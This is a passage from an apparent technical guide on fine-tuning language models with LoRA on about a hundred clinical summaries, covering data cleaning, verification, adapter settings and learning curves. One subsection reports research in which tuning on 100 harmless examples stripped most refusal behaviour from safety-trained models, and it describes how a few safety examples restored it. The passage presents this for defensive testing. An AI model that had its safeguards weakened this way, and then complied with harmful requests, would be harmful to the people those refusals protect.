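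This filter selects records that look real rather than records with accurate summaries. It can keep a record whose summary contradicts its notes, and it will reject a clumsy but accurate one. Jung and colleagues also never tested the classifier on records it hadn't seen. They tuned five models on the combined data, and Llama 3.1 8B did best on most scores. They didn't tune any of the five on the real records alone, so the study can't show whether the invented records helped. Three cardiologists rated ten of the best model's summaries, but the researchers had picked those ten partly for their quality.

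For a set of a hundred, a hospital can give a strong model real records, without having to invent patients, and use its summaries as targets. These have one clear advantage over summaries written by doctors, because the model is given only the source record and can't add details from a bedside conversation. In the hundred-summary experiment, GPT-4 without examples made far fewer unsupported statements than the doctors had, though on different patients.

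The advantage may not hold for longer records. In *Physician- and Large Language Model-Generated Hospital Discharge Summaries* (2025), 22 physicians in San Francisco reviewed summaries of 100 hospital stays without knowing which ones a model had written. They found an average of 2.91 errors in the model's summaries and 1.82 in the physicians'. These counts include omissions, and the reviewers rated the model's summaries less comprehensive than the physicians'.

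### What a stronger model passes on

A model tuned on another model's summaries learns that model's errors as well as its style. Some errors are hard to see because everything in the sentence is right except the reason. In *Comparing artificial intelligence- vs clinician-authored summaries*, a model wrote that a patient's diabetes medication was increased because of worsening control. The record showed that the dose was increased because the patient tolerated the starting dose, and nobody had yet repeated the blood test. Chung and colleagues describe a similar error, in which a summary attributed a patient's intubation to worsening septic shock when the notes said it was for a procedure. These are only two cases, but a reviewer who checks only drugs and diagnoses would miss both errors.

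Target summaries written by a strong model also reflect its choices about what to include. If it always lists every normal test result, all hundred targets will too, and the tuned model will learn this more reliably than it would learn one doctor's quirk. The hospital's preferences, which were the reason for collecting examples, then appear only where a clinician has edited them in. Jung and colleagues warn that their filtered records may carry over biases in style and meaning. *Refining medical large language models* (Alqahtani et al., 2025), a review of medical instruction tuning, recommends human-written data for discharge instructions and model-written data for exploratory work and early training.

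### Editing a draft

Editing combines the two and seems to be the best use of limited time. In *Evaluating Hospital Course Summarization by an Electronic Health Record-Based Large Language Model*, Small, Austrian and colleagues (2025) gave junior doctors in New York pairs of hospital courses for 100 admissions, one by a physician and one by a model, without saying which was which. After ten minutes with the record, the doctors had three minutes to improve each pair. They changed 31.5% of the model's text and 44.8% of the physicians', which is a good argument against using physicians' text unedited.

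Senior physicians then compared the edited versions. They judged the ones that began as model drafts to be more complete, but found more invented content in them. Three minutes of editing wasn't enough to remove it, so someone preparing training data should take longer.

Editors also tend to keep the wording of the draft they are given. In the Seoul study, six physicians wrote notes for 50 cases by hand and later edited the model's drafts of the same cases. Their edited notes overlapped more with the drafts (ROUGE-L 0.83) than with the notes they had written by hand (0.69). An audit of the drafts found one invented passage, about a splint and a dressing that the patient never received. Five of the six physicians deleted it, and the least experienced left it in.

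A sensible procedure for a hundred examples is to have a strong model draft each summary from the same source text that the tuned model will get, then have an experienced clinician edit the draft with the source open. The clinician should list the facts that the summary must contain before reading the draft. Otherwise, they are likely to miss facts that the draft left out.

### Checking every statement

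The next step, labelling the summaries, is slow. Hegselmann and colleagues' two annotators each spent about 30 hours labelling 100 doctor-written summaries, or 18 minutes per summary, and another 6 hours agreeing on the results, for a combined 72 hours. The 100 model-written summaries took each annotator less time, 20 hours for labelling and 4 for agreement, partly because they covered only 20 patients. The paper's introduction gives a total of 70 hours per annotator for the two sets, but the detailed figures add up to 60. Practice on twelve training examples might explain some of the difference.

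Those sources were short. Chung and colleagues' physicians checked statements against all the available notes, which took 1,618 hours for 100 patients. They did more work per patient, with three annotators and two summaries, each split up in two ways, but each judgement still took about 2.4 minutes on average. A hospital that wants to check a hundred summaries against full charts should expect weeks of work, and may do better to choose shorter sources.

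The second clinician should mark the summary before seeing the first one's marks. In the hundred-summary experiment, each annotator missed a good share of the errors on the final list. Chung and colleagues' figures suggest why the clinicians should then discuss their disagreements. On single-fact statements that at least one physician had marked as contradicted by the record, agreement was only about 33%, roughly what you get when one of three physicians objects and the other two don't. A majority vote would throw out most of those objections, some of which are surely correct. For training data it is safer to review each objection, since deleting a true statement usually does less harm than keeping a false one.

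Software can do some of the searching. Chung and colleagues' system, VeriFact, splits a summary into statements, retrieves the most relevant facts from the record for each one, and uses Llama 3.1 70B to classify whether those facts support it. Its results matched the physicians' final verdict up to 92.7% of the time. That figure isn't directly comparable with the 88.5% agreement between individual physicians, because a majority verdict is less noisy than one person's opinion. But it makes VeriFact a plausible tool for a first check, with a clinician settling whatever it flags and checking a sample of what it passes.

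### Revising references by the hundred thousand

Adams, Shing and colleagues (2022), in *Learning to Revise References for Faithful Summarization*, automated the cleaning. Their references were hospital courses from the Boston hospital, and their sources were all the earlier notes from the same stay, which averaged 29 notes and 703 sentences in total. They counted a reference sentence as supported if all its medical terms matched the source and its meaning was close enough to that of a few source sentences. By this test, 59% of the reference sentences (595,300) were unsupported.

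The usual remedy is to drop bad examples. As Adams's thesis, *Generating Faithful and Complete Hospital-Course Summaries from the Electronic Health Record* (2024), points out, this doesn't suit hospital courses, because almost every one has some unsupported content. The team trained a small model to rewrite the sentences instead:

1. They corrupted supported sentences by swapping in related medical terms and having a model fill in deleted words.
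2. They trained the rewriting model to recover each original from its corrupted version and the matching source sentences, and penalised it for producing unsupported text.
3. They gave it the sentences that really were unsupported, generated ten rewrites of each, and kept the one that scored best.

They then trained summarisation models on the results. In the table, coverage is the share of the reference's supported terms that the new summary includes. A clinician gave the ratings, from 1 to 5.

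| Training references | Unsupported terms in new summaries | Coverage | Consistency with the source | Coherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 36.8% | 48.2% | 1.5 | 3.5 |
| Poorly supported references dropped | 18.4% | 46.9% | 3.2 | 3.3 |
| Unsupported sentences rewritten | 5.6% | 57.1% | 3.5 | 2.7 |

Another version, which kept closer to the source's wording, reduced unsupported terms to 3.8%. Keeping the original references and skipping unsupported terms during training hardly helped (33.8%), so the reference sentences had to change.

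The fall from 36.8% to 5.6% probably overstates the method's benefit, since the same term matching both picked the sentences to rewrite and scored the outcome. In the clinician's ratings, which don't depend on that matching, dropping references achieved most of the gain in consistency. But the ratings come from one person and ten cases, and even those took four full days. Coherence got worse, perhaps because the model rewrote each sentence without regard to the rest of the summary.

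A false sentence can also pass a check based on matching terms. In one of the paper's examples, the original reference says a patient received two cough medicines that the source doesn't mention. The rewrite says she was on BiPAP, a breathing mask, when she arrived on the floor. The paper labels this as supported, and the source does mention BiPAP, but it says she had come off it for the transfer and then spent the night on ordinary oxygen.

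A clinician editing a hundred summaries could catch that, keep the text coherent, and restore missing facts. Adams and colleagues couldn't do this by hand for their roughly 45,000 references, because labelling alone, at 18 minutes each, would take one person 13,500 hours. A hospital with a hundred examples can't copy their method, because their rewriting model was trained on 417,318 supported sentences. It could use a current general model to suggest rewrites, as long as a clinician compares each one with the source.

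### Setting cases aside

The validation and test cases should go through the same checks as the training examples. The hospital should split the cases by patient, so that two admissions of the same person don't end up in different sets. It should do this before anyone starts adjusting prompts or settings, and leave the test cases unused until the final evaluation.

Jung and colleagues shuffled real and invented records together and split them at random, so about 1,250 of their 1,714 test cases were probably invented. The scores therefore mostly measure how well the tuned models predict another model's writing. Because the invented records were imitations of real ones, a real record could also be in the test set while its imitation was in the training set.

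Results from a stratified test set need to be weighted by how common each group is among the hospital's patients. Song and colleagues tested on 20 cases without a specialist consultation, 20 with one and 10 with several, which ensures that each group is present but doesn't reflect its frequency. Suppose a model makes one error per summary in ordinary cases and three in rare ones, and the test set has equal numbers of both. The plain average is two errors per summary. If rare cases make up only a tenth of patients, the hospital's average will be 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 3 = 1.2. The hospital should report this weighted average alongside the results for each group, because patients with rare cases still get three errors per summary.

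## Training a low-rank adapter on a hundred examples

Training an adapter on a hundred summaries doesn't take long. Hegselmann and colleagues needed about eight hours for Llama 2 70B on two 80-gigabyte GPUs, and about an hour and a half for the 7-billion-parameter version on a single 24-gigabyte GPU. Choosing the settings and knowing when to stop are harder, because a model usually still produces fluent summaries after a training run that has gone wrong.

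### What the adapter adds to the model

Most of a language model's weights sit in large matrices. Each matrix W multiplies a list of numbers, x, that represents a token in its context, and the result goes on to the next stage. LoRA leaves W as it is and trains a correction beside it:

W' = W + (α/r)BA

If W has m rows and n columns, then A has r rows and n columns, and B has m rows and r columns. The *rank*, r, is small, often between 8 and 64. A condenses the n numbers in x to r numbers, and B turns those into m numbers to add to the usual output. BA is the same size as W, but A and B together have only r(m + n) trained weights, instead of m × n.

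Before training, A holds small random numbers and B holds zeros, so BA is zero and training starts from exactly the model the hospital downloaded. Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret* (2025) explains that changes to A make almost no difference while B is close to zero, so the adapter learns slowly at first and faster as B grows. Runs of under about 100 steps may therefore need a higher learning rate, which is the size of each adjustment to the weights.

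The rank, r, limits how many separate features of the input each correction can respond to. Alpha (α) sets the strength of the correction, and dividing it by r keeps the early changes about the same size at any rank. The *target modules* are the matrices that get an adapter. Each layer of a Llama model has four attention matrices (query, key, value and output), which control what information a token takes from earlier tokens, and three feed-forward matrices, which hold most of the weights. *Dropout* sets a random share of the adapter's inputs, often 5%, to zero at each training step so that the adapter can't rely too heavily on any one input.

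According to *Learning Rate Scaling across LoRA Ranks and Transfer to Full Finetuning* (2026), the rank, α, the starting values and the learning rate together determine how far each training step moves the model. A learning rate that was best at one rank can therefore be wrong at another.

### Sixteen million weights and 14,500 tokens

Llama 2 70B has 80 layers. In each, the query matrix turns 8,192 numbers into 8,192, and the value matrix turns 8,192 into 1,024. An adapter of rank 8 on these two matrices has the following number of trained weights:

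- Query: 8 × (8,192 + 8,192) = 131,072 per layer
- Value: 8 × (8,192 + 1,024) = 73,728 per layer
- All layers: 80 × (131,072 + 73,728) = 16,384,000

That is about 0.02% of the model. The same sum for other choices gives the totals below.

| Matrices with an adapter | Rank 8 | Rank 32 |
|---|---|---|
| Query and value | 16.4 million | 65.5 million |
| All four attention matrices | 32.8 million | 131 million |
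| Attention and feed-forward | 104 million | 414 million |

Even the smallest adapter has far more weights than the data has tokens. Discharge instructions average 145 tokens, so a hundred of them contain about 14,500 target tokens, or one for every 1,100 trained weights. (The hundred in the experiment were somewhat longer than average, because the researchers had dropped the shortest.) Thinking Machines cite earlier work in which networks stored about two bits per weight, and estimate that typical training text carries around one bit per token. On those figures, the adapter has room for more than 2,000 times the information in the summaries, so it could memorise all of them.

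An adapter trained on a hundred examples can still learn something general, because the base model already writes competent prose and training tends to pick up what the examples share before the details of individual patients. If nearly every summary opens with "You were admitted", nearly every training step pushes the weights towards that opening. A detail about one patient's gout pushes them only once per pass, and the details of the other 99 patients push them in other directions. After several passes, the model has learned most of what the examples share, and the main way left to lower the training loss is to memorise individual patients. Early stopping means keeping a version from before that point.

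The spare capacity does little harm at first. Thinking Machines found that learning curves at different ranks were almost identical at the start of training. Using a smaller adapter therefore does not remove the need to stop training in time.

### Scoring only the summary

The training loss measures how improbable the model finds the correct text. For a source x and a summary with tokens y₁, y₂ and so on, it is:

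Loss = −Σ log p(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

The loss covers only the summary's tokens. If it covered the whole text, at the average lengths given earlier, 86% of its terms would train the model to write hospital courses rather than summarise them. Baseten's *Practical LoRA Research* (2025) explains that the source still affects what the model learns, because every prediction in the summary depends on it.

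### Loading the model in 8 or 4 bits

At the usual 16 bits per weight, a 70-billion-weight model takes up about 140 gigabytes, which would nearly fill two 80-gigabyte graphics processors before training began. Hegselmann and colleagues loaded the model at 8 bits, which halves the memory needed. Rounding weights like this is called *quantisation*. QLoRA quantises the frozen model to 8 or 4 bits and trains a higher-precision adapter on top. It can also move some of the optimiser's data to ordinary memory when the graphics processor runs short.

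The rounding lowers accuracy slightly. Shakya, Khaneja and Wagholikar (2025, *For clinical data extraction, QLoRA attains accuracy close to LoRA*) tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to extract structured facts from published case summaries. Ordinary LoRA scored 10 to 20 points higher than the untuned model, and the quantised versions scored 2 to 4 points lower than ordinary LoRA. The 4-bit version needed about two-thirds of ordinary LoRA's peak memory, but the 8-bit version needed slightly more than ordinary LoRA, probably because the software supports it less well. Both quantised versions were slower, taking 40 and 43 hours against 29, or 39% and 47% longer. The paper reports 28% to 32%, but this is how much less time the unquantised run took.

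Those times matter when training on 54,000 examples, but a hospital with a hundred can use the slower method and should quantise only as far as its hardware requires.

### The settings of the hundred-example run

Hegselmann and colleagues trained for 100 steps. Each step averaged the adjustments from 16 examples, so the model went through 1,600 examples, or 16 passes over the hundred. Every 10 steps they checked it on validation cases. They repeated this for every combination of the following settings:

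- rank 8 or 32
- α of 8 or 32
- dropout of 5% or 10%
- adapters on the query and value matrices, or on all four attention matrices
- a learning rate of 0.00002 or 0.0002.

That makes 32 combinations. If the eight hours refer to a single run, the full grid for the 70B model took nearly 11 days. The multiplier α/r runs from 0.25 to 4, so with the two learning rates, some runs changed the model much more strongly than others. The paper's appendix lists the grid but not the best combination, so readers can't copy those settings.

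The search also needed more than a hundred examples. The team used another 100 cases for validation and 100 for testing. With 32 combinations and 10 checks each, they had up to 320 versions to choose from. A hospital with only 15 validation cases would mostly be picking whichever of the 320 scored best by chance. It would do better to fix the rank, α and dropout in advance, try two or three learning rates, and compare a handful of saved versions.

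A hospital should also plan training length in passes through the data rather than in steps. With 70 training examples, 100 steps of 16 examples each come to about 23 passes, which gives the model more opportunity to memorise the examples.

The students had cleaned only the training examples, so scores against the validation summaries would tend to favour versions that add unsupported facts.

### Fourteen thousand letters in Erlangen

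Hou, Bert and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-tuning a local LLaMA-3 large language model*, used much the same method with far more data, drawing on letters from the radiation oncology department of University Hospital Erlangen in Germany. They tested their settings on 560 case summaries, then tuned the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 on 14,479 letters, which took 58 hours. The model had to write the rest of a letter from its header, which contained the diagnoses, history and planned treatment.

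| | Hundred-summary run | Erlangen summaries | Erlangen letters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training examples | 100 | 560 | 14,479 |
| Rank and α | 8 or 32 for each | 32 and 64 | 32 and 64 |
| Target modules | Attention only | Attention, feed-forward and output layer | Attention, feed-forward and output layer |
| Learning rate | 0.00002 or 0.0002 | 0.00001 | 0.00001 |
| Passes | Up to 16 | About 7 | About 8 |

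Five physicians rated ten of the letters on four-point scales. Practical benefit averaged 3.4 and clinic-specific style 3.3, while correctness averaged 2.9 and completeness 2.8. The model had learned the department's salutations and signatures, including doctors' titles that were missing from the header. In one letter written on a Monday, it dated the consultation to the previous Friday, as the department would have done.

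The worst letter was about a woman with recurrent rectal cancer. In the model's letter, a gynaecological examination had shown a large tumour, she had agreed to interstitial brachytherapy (radiation from inside the tissue), and she had appointments on 6 and 10 August. In the real letter, the doctors had found a tumour of two to three centimetres and she had refused the brachytherapy.

These inventions can be traced to the training data. For one physician's letters, Hou and colleagues found that the words "planned treatment" in the header made the model write that the patient had agreed and list appointments, while "recommended treatment" made it write that the patient wanted time to think. The header of the rectal cancer case reads "Planned: Evaluation of the possibility of interstitial brachytherapy", so the same association may well be responsible. The real letters reported conversations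 and examinations that the header didn't contain, so the model could match them only by guessing, and training on 14,479 examples reinforced this.

The correctness scores are probably generous, because raters were told to ignore dates missing from the input. Under that rule, an invented appointment does not count as an error, though it is among the more harmful things such a letter can contain. The researchers suggest that more training data or a fuller input could help in such cases. A fuller input would help, but more letters of the same kind would be just as likely to make the model's guesses more fluent.

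### When an adapter matches full tuning

A low-rank adapter (LoRA) can learn as much from each example as full tuning, which adjusts every weight. Thinking Machines found this in tests on Llama 3 and Qwen3 models, using ranks from 1 to 512 and searching for the best learning rate each time. The result held when the adapter had enough capacity for the information in the data and covered all the layers, especially the feed-forward ones. The best learning rate for LoRA was about ten times that for full tuning, and perhaps fifteen times in short runs.

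A hundred summaries easily meet the condition on capacity. The hundred-summary experiment did not meet the other condition, because its adapters covered only attention matrices, as was common at the time. In Thinking Machines' tests, attention-only adapters did worse than feed-forward ones with the same number of weights, even on small datasets. With a better-placed adapter, Llama 2 might therefore have learned more from the same hundred examples, but it might also have copied the doctors' unsupported statements more thoroughly.

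Thinking Machines measured only loss in their supervised experiments and did not assess the quality of the text. Baseten, a company that sells model hosting, ran a test closer to clinical summarisation, tuning Qwen3-4B to write clinical notes from 1,000 examples. Five automatic graders each passed or failed every note. Ranks 1 to 64 and full tuning all scored poorly, at about 1.7 to 1.8 passes out of 5, with no consistent order. Ranks 1 and 4 fell behind only at 30,000 examples.

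Shernazarov, Svitsov and Shi (2026), in *Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning for Medical Text Summarization*, report that LoRA beat full tuning at summarising research articles. They also tested *prompt tuning*, which keeps the model's weights fixed and trains a few extra vectors (here 20) placed before the input. On Flan-T5-Large, which has 783 million weights, ROUGE-1 was 43.5 for LoRA, 40.7 for full tuning and 37.2 for prompt tuning. The researchers think the small adapter discourages memorising.

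The comparison gave LoRA an advantage, because the researchers searched for its learning rate but used a standard one for full tuning. On the smallest model, full tuning did worse than prompt tuning, which suggests that something was wrong with the settings for full tuning. The task is also a poor guide to hospital work. The models were given only the first 512 tokens of articles averaging 3,100 words, and had to reproduce abstracts whose findings mostly come from the text that was left out. Raising the rank from 4 to 16 added 1.1 points of ROUGE-1, and raising it again to 64 added only 0.2, but this was with nearly 120,000 training examples.

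Full tuning sometimes outperforms LoRA. *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation* (2026) compared them on sorting prompts into safe and unsafe, with 15 runs each. Full tuning averaged 84.6% and LoRA 82.6%, and the 90% interval for the gap was 1.2 to 3.0 points. However, LoRA's learning rate had been set four times too high. In validation, that error lowered LoRA's score by 3.4 points and full tuning's by 0.2.

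The learning rate also explains many of the claimed improvements over LoRA. Lee, Ko and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Rate Matters*, reviewed 64 papers on LoRA variants and found that fewer than 30% had tuned the learning rate. They then compared nine variants with plain LoRA, using a proper learning-rate search for each method. The best scores of all ten were within 1% to 2% of each other. Raising the rank does not reliably improve results either. *A Fine-Grained Analysis of the LoRA Fine-Tuning Landscape* (2026) cites a case in which going from rank 16 to 32 lowered average accuracy from 81.8% to 80.3%.

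The smallest summarisation set in these comparisons had 1,000 examples, so the equivalence at a hundred is an extrapolation. The extrapolation seems safe, since capacity is even less of a limit with fewer examples. A hospital can use plain LoRA at a modest rank on all layers and focus on tuning the learning rate. Published clinical runs have used rates from 0.00001 to 0.0003, so there is no standard value to copy.

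### How training goes wrong

Some faults lie in the software around the model. Instruction-tuned models are trained with a *chat template*, a fixed arrangement of markers that shows where the request ends and the answer begins. In *Cross-Stack Validation of Language-Model Training*, Tran and Dang (2026) tuned a small Qwen3 model on 168,574 clinical questions and answers using two independent sets of software, and compared the results. One set used a generic chat template instead of Qwen3's own, which raised the loss on held-out cases by 0.15. That loss fell by only 0.37 from the first check to the end of the run. Two arithmetic errors changed it by 0.0003.

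The template fault did not show in the training figures, because the loss still fell smoothly. A hospital can catch it before training by printing a few examples exactly as the model will receive them and comparing them with the template that came with the model. Tran and Dang also had a run in which the model was learning but the held-out loss never moved, because the test had loaded the model without its adapter.

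The prompt in daily use should also match the one used in training. Shakya and colleagues trained on a simple prompt, then tried a longer one with detailed instructions and three worked examples. The longer prompt helped the untuned model but made the tuned ones worse. Staff who later try to improve a tuned summariser's prompt may also make its summaries worse.

A model that has trained for too long starts to copy from its training summaries. A program can detect this by searching each new summary for runs of eight or more words that also occur in a training summary but not in the source. Many matches will be harmless general advice, but one that includes a drug, a date or a diagnosis probably describes another patient. Invented follow-up advice is harder to search for because the model can word it differently each time, so someone has to compare every appointment and dose with the source.

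Results also depend on the *random seed*, which sets A's starting values, the order of the examples and the dropout. In *LoRA Enhanced Contrastive Learning with SAS Vision Transformers* (2026), single runs on image models suggested that LoRA matches full tuning only above a certain model size, but the pattern disappeared when the researchers repeated every run with three seeds. Full tuning varied roughly twice as much between seeds as LoRA did, a modest advantage for LoRA. A hospital that compares cleaned with uncleaned examples, or one learning rate with another, should train each version at least three times. Each run on a hundred examples takes little compute, and a difference smaller than the spread between seeds is weak evidence that one version is better.

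Validation loss does not always track quality. LIMA picked model versions by hand because answers kept improving while the loss got worse. One possible reason is that a model late in training puts most of its probability on a single wording. If that wording is "your heart was not pumping well" and the reference says "you had heart failure", the loss goes up although the summary is right. A wrong dose, however, barely raises the loss, just as it barely lowers ROUGE, so a version with a lower loss can still make more dangerous errors. Across Baseten's seven tuned models, final training loss explained about half the variation in graded quality, and with so few models even that could be chance.

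The loss is still useful for discarding versions that have plainly failed. To choose among the rest, a clinician should read summaries from several saved versions, say after two, four, eight and sixteen passes through the training examples, alongside the source text.

### Tuning on facts the model doesn't know

Tuning can change a model's behaviour far beyond the task. Gekhman and colleagues showed in 2024 that teaching a model new facts makes it more likely to invent others. *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (2026) tracked this effect during training, using questions that the model had to answer from memory. In the first one or two passes through the training set, the model learned the format of the task, and its accuracy on held-out questions peaked at 93%. As it memorised the unfamiliar facts in the training set, its accuracy on the held-out questions fell by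 about 15 percentage points. When the researchers left out the unfamiliar facts, accuracy stayed level.

Everything about a patient is new to a model, but that needn't cause the same trouble in summarisation, because the model can lower its loss by learning to take facts from the source when they are there. Unsupported statements in the training summaries are the closest equivalent to the unfamiliar facts in these experiments, which is another reason to remove them and to stop training early. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) reviews evidence that newly learned answers become more probable even in unrelated contexts. One patient's drug could therefore turn up in another's summary. This is an argument by analogy, since the experiments mostly tested recall without a source.

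### Lost abilities and weakened safeguards

A hundred harmless examples can also undo part of a model's earlier training. In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) took models that refused nearly all harmful requests and tuned them on 100 harmless examples. Afterwards, harmful requests succeeded up to 85.7% of the time. General knowledge suffered much less, and accuracy on science questions fell by about 10%. Randomly chosen examples did about as much damage as examples chosen in other ways.

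Guo and colleagues found that the tuned models could still recognise harmful requests. The internal signal for refusing still rose through the layers, but a stronger signal for complying overrode it near the output. LoRA reduced the early damage, but it protected less as the amount of training data grew.

Because the knowledge is still there, the repair can be small. Guo and colleagues restored refusals with a few safety examples. In *Safety at One Shot*, Zhang, He and colleagues (2026) report full recovery in five models from a single safety example, without loss of usefulness. A hospital could add several safety examples to its hundred and test refusals before and after tuning.

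It can also limit the damage by switching the adapter off for every task except summarising, which brings back the original model.

Few people will ask a discharge summariser for anything harmful, so losing refusals matters less than losing other cautious habits, such as stating that the record doesn't give a dose. If tuning can override these habits as easily as refusals, a hundred summaries of complete records could weaken them, and a few examples that correctly note missing information might be enough to preserve them. Neither *When Safety Routing Breaks* nor *Safety at One Shot* tested this, but a hospital can do so by deleting a dose from a few validation records and comparing the model's summaries of them before and after tuning.

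## Measuring whether a hundred was enough

Testing a tuned model on new patients shows how good its summaries are, but not whether fifty examples would have done as well or two hundred would have done better. To find that out, a hospital needs a *learning curve*, which plots performance against the number of training examples.

### Drawing the curve

The hospital sets aside its test cases, then shuffles the remaining examples and takes the first 25, 50 and 100, plus the first 200 and 400 if it has that many. It trains a new adapter on each set, always starting from the same downloaded model, and has every version summarise the same test cases. The untuned model summarises them too, which gives the result for zero examples.

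The sets are nested, so each contains all the smaller ones. A change between 50 and 100 therefore comes from the fifty added examples and not from swapping one group of patients for another. The results can still depend on the order of the examples, for instance if the only good liver failure case is among the first 25, so the hospital should repeat the procedure at least three times with a new shuffle and a new random seed. *Sample Size Considerations for Fine-Tuning Large Language Models* used 2,500 subsamples drawn from 490 documents to find how many examples a model needs for a simpler task, picking out the names of people and organisations. In summarisation, Shernazarov and colleagues found that ROUGE-1 varied by only about 0.2 points across three seeds, but they had nearly 120,000 training examples. The spread with a hundred is probably wider.

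A hospital with a hundred examples in total can draw only the left half of the curve. If it has 70 for training, it can compare models trained on 18, 35 and 70. If going from 35 to 70 examples reduces errors by clearly more than the spread between runs, another 70 will probably help too, though less, and the hospital can roughly estimate how much before paying clinicians to write them. The spread at 70 will look smaller than it should, because every run uses the same 70 patients and changes only the random seed.

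Training length can distort the curve. If every model makes the same number of passes through its examples, one trained on 400 examples gets 16 times as many weight updates as one trained on 25, and it may score higher partly because it trained for longer. Saving several checkpoints at each size and using validation cases to choose among them avoids most of this problem.

The learning rate can also make a learning curve misleading. In *Human level information extraction from clinical reports with finetuned language models* (Liu, Lian and colleagues, 2025), an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 extracted every requested fact correctly from 89.3% of reports with a learning rate of 0.0001, but from only 5.0% with a rate of 0.001. At the higher rate, the curve could stay near zero as examples were added, suggesting that they taught the model nothing.

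### Separate curves for separate errors

The hospital should plot format errors, omissions and unsupported statements separately, because one can improve while another gets worse. Losch, Büscher and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning LLMs on Small Medical Datasets*, tuned the 8-billion-weight Llama 3 to extract measurements from German cardiology reports and return them under fixed field names. The table shows their results on 100 test reports. The last column, calculated from the other two, excludes answers with the wrong field names.

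| Training reports | Answers with wrong field names | Answers entirely correct | Correct share of the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 17 | 77 | 93% |
| 100 | 2 | 77 | 79% |
| 200 | 13 | 80 | 92% |
| 300 | 1 | 94 | 95% |
| 398 | 0 | 90 | 90% |

A hundred examples nearly eliminated format errors, but content errors replaced them, so the number of entirely correct answers stayed at 77. Accuracy among correctly formatted answers fell from 93% to 79%. Part of that fall may come from harder reports that were previously left out of this figure because their answers were misformatted. The return to 13 format errors with 200 examples is probably chance, since Losch and colleagues describe only one training run at each size.

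*Fine-tuning and structured prompting strategies for question answering* reports a similar result for models that answered 16 questions about research papers on HIV. One question asked which drugs the patients had taken before sampling. Tuning raised the accuracy of Llama-3.1-70B from 43.3% to 70.7%, but its recall, which drops when a model misses an answer that is in the paper, fell from 66.7% to 40.4%. A summariser that changed this way would make fewer unsupported statements but leave out more, and a single overall score would show an improvement.

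### Reading the curve

It helps to plot the number of examples on a logarithmic scale, so that each doubling takes up the same width.

The error count has reached a plateau when adding examples changes it by no more than the spread between runs. The model may have learned all it can from examples of this kind, or errors in the examples may be keeping the count up. If the doctors' summaries contain almost three unsupported statements each, the model's count can level off near that figure, and another hundred summaries from the same doctors will not lower it. Removing the unsupported statements from the existing hundred would then be a better use of time.

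When scores rise slowly, as with the power law for mathematics and coding, there is no natural point at which to stop adding examples. *Automatic Summarization of Doctor-Patient Encounter Dialogues Using Large Language Model* (Lyu, Peng and colleagues, 2024) reports a slow rise for a 20-billion-weight clinical model tuned to turn short dialogues into sections of a note. ROUGE-1 was 0.14 with 5 examples, 0.30 with 100, 0.32 with 200 and 0.36 with all 1,201. (These scores run from 0 to 1, as do the others in this section.) A hundred examples gave about five-sixths of the full score, and a tenfold increase from there raised the score by about 18%. The result may overstate how well small sets work, because the researchers chose theirs to cover the 20 kinds of section in the data, which a random hundred might not do. They also used prompt tuning rather than an adapter, and the notes averaged only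 40 words.

When a learning curve has a threshold, performance stays low until there are enough training examples, then jumps. This shape is the most misleading for a hospital with few examples, because every training set size it can test may be below the threshold.

### Five to a thousand chest X-ray reports

The clearest threshold in clinical summarisation comes from a March 2026 study by the same University of Florida group. In *Improving Automatic Summarization of Radiology Reports through Mid-Training of Large Language Models*, Lyu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained nine models to write the impression of a chest X-ray report from its findings. They used OpenI, a public collection of 3,955 reports from Indiana University.

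The models had 0.2, 0.7 or 3 billion weights and one of three kinds of earlier training. T5 was trained on general web text. GatorTronT5 was trained on more than 90 billion words, mostly notes from the University of Florida's hospitals. GatorTronT5-Radio also went through *mid-training*, which is extra training on unlabelled text from the target field before tuning on examples. Its mid-training text came from a large collection of chest X-ray reports from the Boston hospital.

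The researchers tuned each model on 5, 10, 20, 30, 50, 100, 200, 500 and 1,000 reports. Without mid-training, the smallest model needed about 200 reports before its ROUGE-L rose substantially, from 0.17 to 0.34. The two larger models made a comparable jump with fewer reports. A hospital that tuned the smallest model on a hundred reports would have seen very little improvement and might have given up on tuning.

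Mid-training removed most of the threshold. With five examples, the smallest GatorTronT5 scored 0.47 with mid-training and 0.10 without it. With the whole training set, the scores were 0.53 and 0.50, so the mid-trained model reached nearly nine-tenths of its final score with five examples.

Five reports can't have taught the model that much. During mid-training, Lyu and colleagues joined the findings and impression of each report into one passage, hid stretches of it and trained the model to fill them in. Whenever a hidden stretch fell in the impression, this meant writing part of an impression with the findings available. The model had therefore encountered the form of the task many times before the five examples, which mainly had to elicit what it had already learned. A version mid-trained on findings alone would show how much of the gain came from learning radiologists' language, but the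 study doesn't include one.

The threshold may partly reflect short training. Every run used the same settings, with 16 examples to a step, so one pass takes about 13 steps with 200 examples but only one with five. If the number of passes was also the same, the smallest runs made about a thirteenth as many adjustments as the runs on 200, and with more passes the jump might have come with fewer examples. The paper also describes only one random subset of each size, so the position of the jump is approximate.

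Scoring a fixed sentence as a baseline would also help. Many chest X-ray impressions are some version of "no acute abnormality", so a model can overlap a good deal with the reference impressions by writing that every time.

After training on the full set, the models scored as follows. The second figure in each cell is *RadGraph-F1*, which compares the medical entities and their relations in the new impression with those in the reference.

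| Weights | General text only | Clinical text | Clinical text and mid-training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 billion | 0.487 / 0.423 | 0.502 / 0.442 | 0.528 / 0.459 |
| 0.7 billion | 0.537 / 0.485 | 0.553 / 0.497 | 0.571 / 0.503 |
| 3 billion | 0.607 / 0.550 | 0.616 / 0.543 | 0.636 / 0.566 |

Model size mattered more than mid-training. A general model with 3 billion weights closes almost nine-tenths of the RadGraph-F1 gap between the smallest general model (0.423) and the best mid-trained model (0.566), the comparison Lyu and colleagues use to support mid-training. They report RadGraph-F1 only for the full training set, so it isn't clear whether the facts improved along with the wording with 200 reports.

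How well these results apply to a hospital depends on which model it starts from. These models were small, and the paper describes no instruction tuning for any of them. A current instruction-tuned model can write an impression from a prompt alone, so it is unlikely to need 200 examples before tuning has any effect.

### Curves from other clinical tasks

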